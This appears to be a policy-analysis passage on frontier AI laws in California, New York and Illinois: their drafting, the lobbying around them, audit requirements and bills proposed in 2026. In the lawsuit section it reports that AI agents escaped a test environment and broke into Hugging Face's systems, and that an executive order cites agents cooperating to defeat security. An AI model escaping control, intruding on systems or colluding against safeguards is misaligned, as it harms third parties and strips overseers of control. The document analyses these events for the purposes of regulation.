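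Cloud companies would also have had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. The maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any covered model.

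The bill became stricter, then milder. A California Assembly committee proposed removing the "limited duty exemption", which freed developers from most duties if they determined that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. It also proposed audits and a board to oversee a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener asking him to drop the new regulator and the state's power to penalize developers before any harm occurred. The August amendments abolished the division, narrowed that power and removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

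OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, as did several Bay Area members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in favor, some of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill.

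In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI made an indirect exit threat, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that the industry had made the same prediction about the 2018 privacy law.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and gave three main reasons. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. He also wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. In his veto message, he mentioned how many leading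 AI companies are based in California, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The first two objections would justify a broader law that also covered small models in risky uses. The law Newsom signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and still applied regardless of how customers used a model, but it required less of developers. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to the outcome than his objections to the bill's scope, as the leniency view would predict.

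### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would disclose how they manage risks and report incidents, the law would protect whistleblowers, and outside evaluators would check the companies' claims.

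Wiener had filed SB 53 that January as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report, he added transparency rules. According to a September 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee, the bill was "much narrower than its predecessor" and took a very light-touch approach.

The bill also became milder in its last months. In July a California Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening startups, and the final law set it at $500 million. The July amendments required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but didn't require them to be able to, and the signed act doesn't require the disclosure either. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final act doesn't require audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the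 weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, but trade groups remained opposed. The Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline that the bill was "overly prescriptive" and had the same problems that led to the 2024 veto.

### What SB 53 requires

The act has two tiers. A frontier developer is any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, as McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also:

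- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models and say how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain model behaviors, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

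Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Employers may not retaliate against staff who work on safety risks and report a serious danger or a violation, and whistleblowers who win in court can recover their legal fees. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

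### What California gave up between the two bills

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None beyond following the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No duty |
| Outside checks | Annual independent audit | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
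| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No duty |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 was stricter in one way. The attorney general can seek penalties when a company breaks its own framework, even if no one has been hurt or threatened.

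The clearest record of who asked for a change is from 2024, when Anthropic made written requests before the state dropped the regulator. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, had been among the loudest critics of the shutdown duty, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it. The duty of care disappeared when Newsom's working group chose disclosure as the basis for the new law. The loss of audits in 2025 is harder to connect to a particular company, though the industry lobbied hard that summer.

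Most of the remaining requirements were a small burden for the leading companies. In a California Senate press release, Jessica Newman, who studies AI security at Berkeley and supported SB 53, said it built on the companies' voluntary commitments. Schneiberg and Bartley found that insurers facing hostile politics preferred laws that relied on publicity, as SB 53 does. But most of the AI industry didn't ask for SB 53, and the state's working group made its own case for starting with disclosure, arguing that officials knew too little to write detailed rules.

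Newsom thought the law did "a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stricter AI rules. The paper's main criticism of the law was that nobody independent checks what the companies report.

### SB 53's first year

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. The attorney general's office says it is monitoring whether developers comply, and from January 2027 OES will publish anonymized annual summaries of the incident reports it receives. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, the state still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, exactly which companies the law covers, and how to sort the incident reports.

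By the time the study came out in November 2026, Cuéllar, one of the working group's leaders, had a job at Anthropic. A member of the study's advisory group had joined OpenAI, and one of the study's writers had joined OES, which receives the incident reports. The small community around the industry gives California the expertise that the early-action view describes, but it also means that people who advise the state may later work for the companies it regulates.

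In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying outside evaluators of AI risk. The state's Government Operations Agency will set standards of expertise and independence for these evaluators, called "independent verification organizations". Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the system as voluntary. A companion bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan created a registry of AI auditors. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had agreed in June to make their bills work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

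California law does not require developers to hire one of these organizations, though the organizations may end up doing the annual audits that Illinois will require. For a year and a half after the working group recommended outside checks, the state had disclosure rules but no binding requirement for outside verification.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more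 than 80 incidents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27.

The suit names both the nonprofit and the company. It relies on two older areas of California law, which ban unfair or deceptive business practices and let the state act against a "public nuisance", something that interferes with rights the public shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a court to order changes in how the company works and make it pay penalties and give up profits from the alleged violations.

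OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Its spokesman told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The penalty for unfair competition is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants together would owe $400,000. It could instead count misleading statements to individual customers, which would make the total much larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders and the claim on its profits are probably the larger threat.

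The break-in also exposed a gap in SB 53. The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if its behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had any duty to report the break-in. Bauer-Kahan's office points out that most of what the public knows about the summer's incidents comes from reports the companies chose to publish.

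### Newsom's order and recommendations

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up plans for stronger AI safety rules. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites as background several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security measures. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

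The resulting recommendations came out in Washington, D.C., on 18 November. They call for mandatory safety standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

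### The bills of 7 December 2026

Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the new session, including four that deal directly with frontier developers. Committees will start work on the bills in January 2027.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentator's reading of the bill texts, calls it SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The main changes, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) also sets out, are these:

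| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who has the strongest duties | Companies with over $500 million in revenue | Companies spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Loss of control without injury | Usually not reportable | Reportable in cases like those of summer 2026 |
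| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency powers | None | OES could issue orders to contain an incident |

Lowering the compute threshold matters because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models every year. Measuring companies by research spending instead of revenue would also cover well-funded laboratories that have little to sell yet.

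AB 1 would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large developers, so the companies could not choose the most lenient ones. These evaluators would work inside the company, whereas auditors typically check its records afterward. Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risk before using a new model internally, as well as before releasing it. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came from models under evaluation.

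AB 1's emergency orders would restore part of the shutdown power that SB 53 left out, and a public official could decide when to use it. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down a model, but left that decision mostly to them.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would regulate how fast companies build stronger models. Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power used to build stronger systems, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of a new model, and require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks.

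Before imposing these limits, the state would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories and that OES would adjust the caps every quarter.

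A cap on research's share of computing is easier to write into law than to enforce. Suppose a company spends 60% of its computing on research and the state caps that share at 40%. The company could comply by moving a third of its research computing to other work, which would slow its research. It could also leave its research unchanged and expand its total computing by half, using the addition to serve customers. A proportional cap might have little effect on a company whose sales are growing fast. Roon, an OpenAI employee who writes under that name, supports much of SB 27 but worries about fractional limits. Absolute limits would avoid this problem, and Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing them too, but officials would then have to choose the right number.

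McNerney's SB 11 would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). SB 13 appears to be his companion bill and would require continuous human oversight of AI development by the kind of outside evaluators that SB 813 established. Passing SB 13 would make a voluntary system mandatory within about a year of its creation.

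Bonta's department is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. AB 1 has a better chance because the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. SB 27 is more radical, and Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, writes that he would not have supported anything like it a year earlier.

### Did incidents at the laboratories cause the change?

The timing suggests that the summer's incidents prompted Newsom's order, Bonta's lawsuit and Bauer-Kahan's bill, all of which cite them. California's breach-notice law and Massachusetts' data security rule had also followed local failures.

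But the harm in this case was not local. Hugging Face is based in New York, and OpenAI announced the attack publicly, so any state could have used the incident as a reason to legislate. California, however, had authority over OpenAI's headquarters, an attorney general who already met its executives regularly under the 2025 restructuring agreement, and voters who hear about the industry constantly. Irene Liu, who heads Stanford Law School's AI Initiative, told Focal News (*California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026) that California feels it must regulate companies that are "right in our backyard", and that federal inaction made the need stronger.

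Illinois enacted mandatory audits on 6 July, two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure and without an incident to prompt it. California's legislators were then working on a voluntary system, and they still passed a voluntary one at the end of August, after the attack became public, perhaps only because the session was ending and the bills were nearly finished. The sequence still fits the leniency view fairly well, because the host state considered mandatory audits only after a shock, when a state without a leading laboratory had already adopted them.

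Politics may also explain some of it. Newsom was about to leave office and presented his plan as a contrast with President Trump, so he had less reason than in 2024 to worry about the state's relations with the companies. He could also recommend measures that his successor would have to sign.

### Laboratory employees as a constituency for regulation

Many AI researchers in California have supported regulating their industry, even though economists who write about regulatory capture usually treat an industry's workers as its allies, since strict rules threaten their jobs. Kentucky's tobacco farmers and Michigan's car workers, for example, would have had good reason to oppose rules on their products.

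In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. About ten times as many employees signed it as backed SB 1047 in 2024. When legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both, and his colleague Leo Gao said he was very excited. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and said he hoped Google would support them.

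Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke beside Becker and Bonta when they presented SB 27. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Adler argued that companies face so much competitive pressure that they skip basic safety practices. A researcher who wants their own company to succeed may still want a law that slows every company down, because a company that slowed down alone would only fall behind.

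These researchers matter more for what they can tell legislators than for their votes. Even if all 1,100 signatories lived in California, they would be a tiny share of its voters. But their accounts of what happens inside the companies weaken the industry's usual argument that outsiders don't understand the technology. They also make a threat to leave less believable, because a laboratory would struggle to move its researchers to another state to escape a law that many of them want.

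The evidence that employees caused the change is still weak. The July letter was a request to Washington, not Sacramento, for an international effort. DeepMind's headquarters are in London, so not all of the support is local. More than 100 employees backed SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The incidents may have changed the minds of both employees and legislators at the same time, although the Hugging Face attack probably had little influence on the July letter because it had been public for only a week.

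A better guess is that the researchers shaped what the bills contain. Concern about recursive self-improvement came largely from people in and around the laboratories, who could see how much of the research AI was already doing. California legislators addressed that concern in a bill within months. SB 27's limits on computing also depend on knowing how laboratories allocate it, which is hard to learn from outside.

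### Lobbying, election spending and warnings of departure

The companies' own lobbyists oppose the researchers and have had more success in Sacramento. They helped defeat SB 1047 and weaken SB 53. In August 2025 Meta announced a political committee that would spend tens of millions of dollars supporting California candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Spending on this scale can influence legislators even if it changes few election results, because they know that voting for a strict bill might bring an expensive campaign against them.

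The industry's campaign spending doesn't seem to have deterred legislators in 2026. *Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November's national midterm elections while groups favoring AI safety did well. The national results are not evidence about any particular California race, but they probably made legislators less afraid of the spending. Both Newsom and his successor now support stricter rules, so companies cannot count on another veto.

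The legislators proposing the strictest rules come from the region that would lose the most if the companies left, which is evidence against the leniency view. Wiener represents San Francisco, Becker is from Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters, and Bauer-Kahan and McNerney are from the eastern suburbs of the Bay Area. However, several of the Bay Area's members of Congress opposed SB 1047. One possible reason for the difference is that state legislators can pass a state law themselves, while the members of Congress were commenting on someone else's bill.

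Companies can again warn that they will leave California, and SB 27 would give them a stronger reason to do so than SB 53 did. Publishing a framework is a very small burden for a developer, so leaving the state to avoid it would make no sense. A binding limit on research could make a developer lose its lead over a rival in another state or country. Moving its offices would probably not free a company from the law, so it would have to give up the California market or go to court, perhaps arguing that federal law displaces the state's. Going to court seems likely to hurt a company much less than leaving or complying.

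The companies' public position is also less hostile than it was in 2024. Becker says people at AI companies have told him they are "terrified" of where the technology is heading. In its reply to Bonta, OpenAI promised to help advance "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". OpenAI could endorse AB 1 on that basis and still lobby against the compute limits in SB 27, much as Amazon planned to narrow any privacy law it could not prevent.

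## Frontier AI in New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law mostly regulates companies based in California. New York and Illinois have regulated the same companies, although none of the leading developers has its headquarters in either state. New York's law ended up similar to California's. Illinois copied most of California's text and added a requirement for an annual outside audit.

Developers rarely publish headcounts by state, so it is hard to say how many people work on frontier AI in New York or Illinois. In 2024, New York's share of US AI job postings was a little over a third of California's, which makes it a partial host. Illinois was not among the three states whose shares California's governor cited, so its share was presumably smaller. From January 2027, both states will require large developers to list their in-state offices, but not how many people work in them.

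### How New York's bill changed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, SB 1047 inspired the bill. Bores wanted laboratories to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. The final law kept the safety plan and disclosure requirements.

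| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | None |
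| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Largest penalty, first and repeat | 5% and 15% of the cost of training compute | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The first version is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

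The amended act is broader than the earlier versions in some ways. It counts harm to more than 50 people as catastrophic, where they required 100, and its list of dangers now includes models that evade their developer's control. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive companies' reports and can write further reporting rules.

The bill lost its audit requirement and whistleblower protections before the legislature voted. Bores's office explained that New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Nobody seems to have publicly explained why the audit was removed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York initially passed an audit requirement and then quietly stripped it under heavy industry influence, but the text the State Senate passed in June 2025 has no audit requirement.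 The best-documented lobbying came after that vote, so it can't explain the removal.

### Pressure on Governor Hochul

New York Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and could offer to sign it in exchange for "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature passes afterward. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. She had signed the amendment by 27 March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

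The industry had used those six months to campaign. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, donated to Hochul's reelection campaign and worked to defeat Bores, who was running for Congress. Another group that Andreessen Horowitz supports spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from the head of Tech:NYC, an industry group that had lobbied against the bill, and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future.

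Supporters of the bill gave money too. In October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul that drew AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000. Supporters also wrote 73 of the 79 letters to legislators about the bill, and polls found that 84% of New Yorkers favored it. Hochul still insisted on California's approach. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the talks and that the governor's office would not accept the sponsors' view.

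The newspaper estimates that the provisions New York took from California are about 95% the same as the original. This is good evidence that the industry pressed for a weaker law and got one, though no published document connects a company to a particular deletion. Hochul also had a legitimate reason of her own to want the same rules as California.

In Vogel's "California effect", other places raise their standards toward California's. New York instead weakened a stricter bill to bring it closer to California's text. The industry secured this change in a state with few laboratories to lose, as it had done with Utah's privacy law.

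The amendment postponed the effective date of the act that Hochul signed in December from March 2026 to January 2027, so the law was not in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The original text would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of their controls, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Whether the break-in met that test is arguable, but the original text came much closer to covering it than California's narrower definition, which New York and Illinois both copied.

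### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois acted quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026), a Senate floor amendment replaced the entire text of a bill that dated from January 2025. In late May 2026, the Senate passed the new Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026). The House passed it unanimously about a week later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Opponents therefore had weeks to lobby the governor, compared with six months in New York.

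The Illinois bill didn't divide the parties much. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, called it bipartisan. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains the law without criticizing it and notes that legislators modeled it on California's and New York's laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially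 complied, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Illinois took much of its audit requirement from New York's discarded draft, sometimes almost word for word. In both texts, the requirement takes effect on the general start date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Both require the developer to keep the audit report for five years after it stops offering the model, and both ask the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". California's SB 1047, which inspired New York's bill, also required an annual audit. The strictest part of the Illinois law therefore probably began in SB 1047, which California's legislature passed but its governor vetoed.

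Illinois was milder than New York's draft in several ways:

- New York's auditor would have reported any instance of noncompliance, while Illinois asks only about material ones.
- New York's attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report, while the Illinois act entitles officials to a redacted copy.
- New York's audit would have covered the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Illinois has no such ban.

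The Illinois audit is also narrower than some summaries suggest. It covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, but not the separate duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The NYU Stern Center calls the audit relatively modest because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The center notes that several laboratories make commitments too vague for anyone to audit, such as that they "may" consult outside experts.

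### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the stricter law

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, even though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. They argued that its audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

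The trade groups had a point about the shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on the law, expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. The NYU Stern Center argues that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time and reason to prepare. That seems right for methods and staff but less convincing for safety standards, which experts still dispute. Auditors can, however, check a company against its own framework without agreed standards.

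The two companies probably supported the law because it would cost them little. They already had to publish and follow a framework in California, and Latham & Watkins expected companies with existing compliance programs to need only modest adjustments. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and forbidden some releases, while SB 315 leaves those decisions to the company and requires someone to check its paperwork. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so the companies don't face the private lawsuits that made Illinois's biometric law expensive.

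They also had something to gain. Cooley, another law firm, suggests that outside verification can increase the confidence of regulators, customers and investors, though it warns that an audit report could show regulators where a company has failed or become evidence against it in court. A developer that already keeps its promises gains more from an audit than a rival that doesn't. By Stigler's reasoning, a rule can also handicap competitors. The audit could do this to other large laboratories with weaker safety programs, but not to small companies, since it covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

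OpenAI also wanted states to adopt the same rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' common approach as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The companies haven't published their internal reasoning, so how much each motive mattered is a guess. OpenAI's support for this audit isn't evidence that it would accept a law limiting what it can build or release.

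### The three laws compared

The table is based on the Illinois statute, the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, for California, Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment in March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
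| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
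| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney general; emergency management agency for registration |

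Some summaries still use older figures for New York. Levi and colleagues, for example, list a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a threshold of 100 casualties, both from the 2025 text that the amendment repealed.

The penalties are small in all three states. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the main duties. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek these fines only from large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report critical incidents, but they face no fine under either act if they don't.

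New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the law. In Mulligan and Shleifer's theory, fixed costs delay regulation, so a state that can charge them to a few companies in California has less reason to wait. Companies can't avoid the fee by having no office in the state, because both laws cover models that operate there. MultiState thinks New York's statement of this scope might help its law survive a claim that it unconstitutionally burdens trade between states.

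According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California and Illinois bar local governments from regulating frontier AI, while New York's act doesn't address local regulation. Chicago therefore couldn't write its own frontier AI rules, as Cambridge did for recombinant DNA in 1977.

### The case for aligned state laws

When every state uses the same definitions, a developer can write one framework, train its staff once and adapt its reports slightly for each regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a de facto national standard, since developers will sell the same models in all three states. A legislature that copies the text also doesn't have to define a frontier model or a catastrophic risk. Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a substitute for rules that Congress had been unwilling to pass, according to the Daily Herald.

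One argument for keeping the common rules light is that frontier AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, therefore calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

The main objection to alignment is that it can lock in the weakest version of a law. The San Francisco Public Press argues that lobbyists who failed to get a single standard from Washington got something almost as good from the states. New York's law is evidence for this view, because aligning it meant dropping the ban on dangerous releases and cutting fines by 90%. But Illinois kept the common definitions and still added a duty, which is evidence against it.

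Aligning with California's law doesn't have to lower standards, but it gives opponents of a stricter bill an easy argument, because any departure from California's text looks like a new burden. An audit requirement could withstand that argument because a company can hire an auditor without changing its California framework. A ban on dangerous releases would have required a different kind of law.

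Illinois also tried to keep a future federal standard from weakening its rules. California and New York let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard only for incident reporting, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Illinois allows this for the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits that are at least as strict. Congress could still pass a law that displaced all three states' laws. Wilson Sonsini thinks the Illinois law may be the most exposed to a federal challenge because of its audits.

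### Other states

Few states have tried to regulate frontier developers. MultiState tracks thousands of AI bills but counts only a handful each session that deal with catastrophic risks. Connecticut's 2026 law, Senate Bill 5, includes whistleblower protections modeled on California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. The ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and large developers must set up anonymous reporting channels by January 2027. The law does not require audits. The Massachusetts Senate voted for mandatory audits in July, but the bill remains in negotiations.

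Before SB 315, Illinois legislators introduced House Bill 3506, whose findings included a warning that AI without proper human control could create "novel threats to public safety". The bill did not become law.

### Did Illinois go further because it hosts no leading laboratory?

The three signing dates fit a simple pattern better than the history of the bills does. In that pattern, the host state goes first with a mild law and a state without the industry later passes a stricter one.

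New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. If Hochul had signed it promptly, New York would have had the country's first frontier AI law, and a much stricter one than California's, but California's governor acted sooner. California's legislature had also passed SB 1047 in 2024, which was stricter than anything now in force in the three states. Legislators in both California and New York were willing to go further than their governors. In Illinois, Pritzker signed the bill with its audit requirement intact.

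California's SB 53 made it easier for Illinois to be strict. It listed what a developer's framework must cover, which gave auditors something to check. It also required developers to write those frameworks, so by 2026 an audit was one extra cost rather than a whole new system, which probably weakened the companies' opposition. But Illinois didn't strictly need SB 53, because New York's original bill required a safety protocol and an audit of it. Without SB 53, Illinois might have copied that bill and ended up with a stricter law, or its version might have met opposition as fierce as SB 1047 did and never become law.

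The later date could also explain the audit. By May 2026 legislators could see that California's law hadn't driven developers away, and OpenAI had changed its position. Decisions that other states made in the same year help to separate the date from hosting:

| State | Decision in 2026 | Leading laboratory's headquarters? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Signed an amendment without audits in March | No |
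| Connecticut | Passed only whistleblower protections | No |
| Illinois | Made audits mandatory in July | No |
| Massachusetts | Senate voted for mandatory audits in July | No |
| California | Set up a voluntary system in September | Yes |

Timing alone doesn't seem to explain which states required audits. By September, California had more experience than any other state and had just seen the Hugging Face attack, yet it chose a voluntary system. This is some evidence for the leniency view, but the bills introduced there in December 2026 would go beyond Illinois, so the difference may turn out to be a delay. Lacking a leading laboratory wasn't enough to make a state require audits either, since New York and Connecticut didn't require them.

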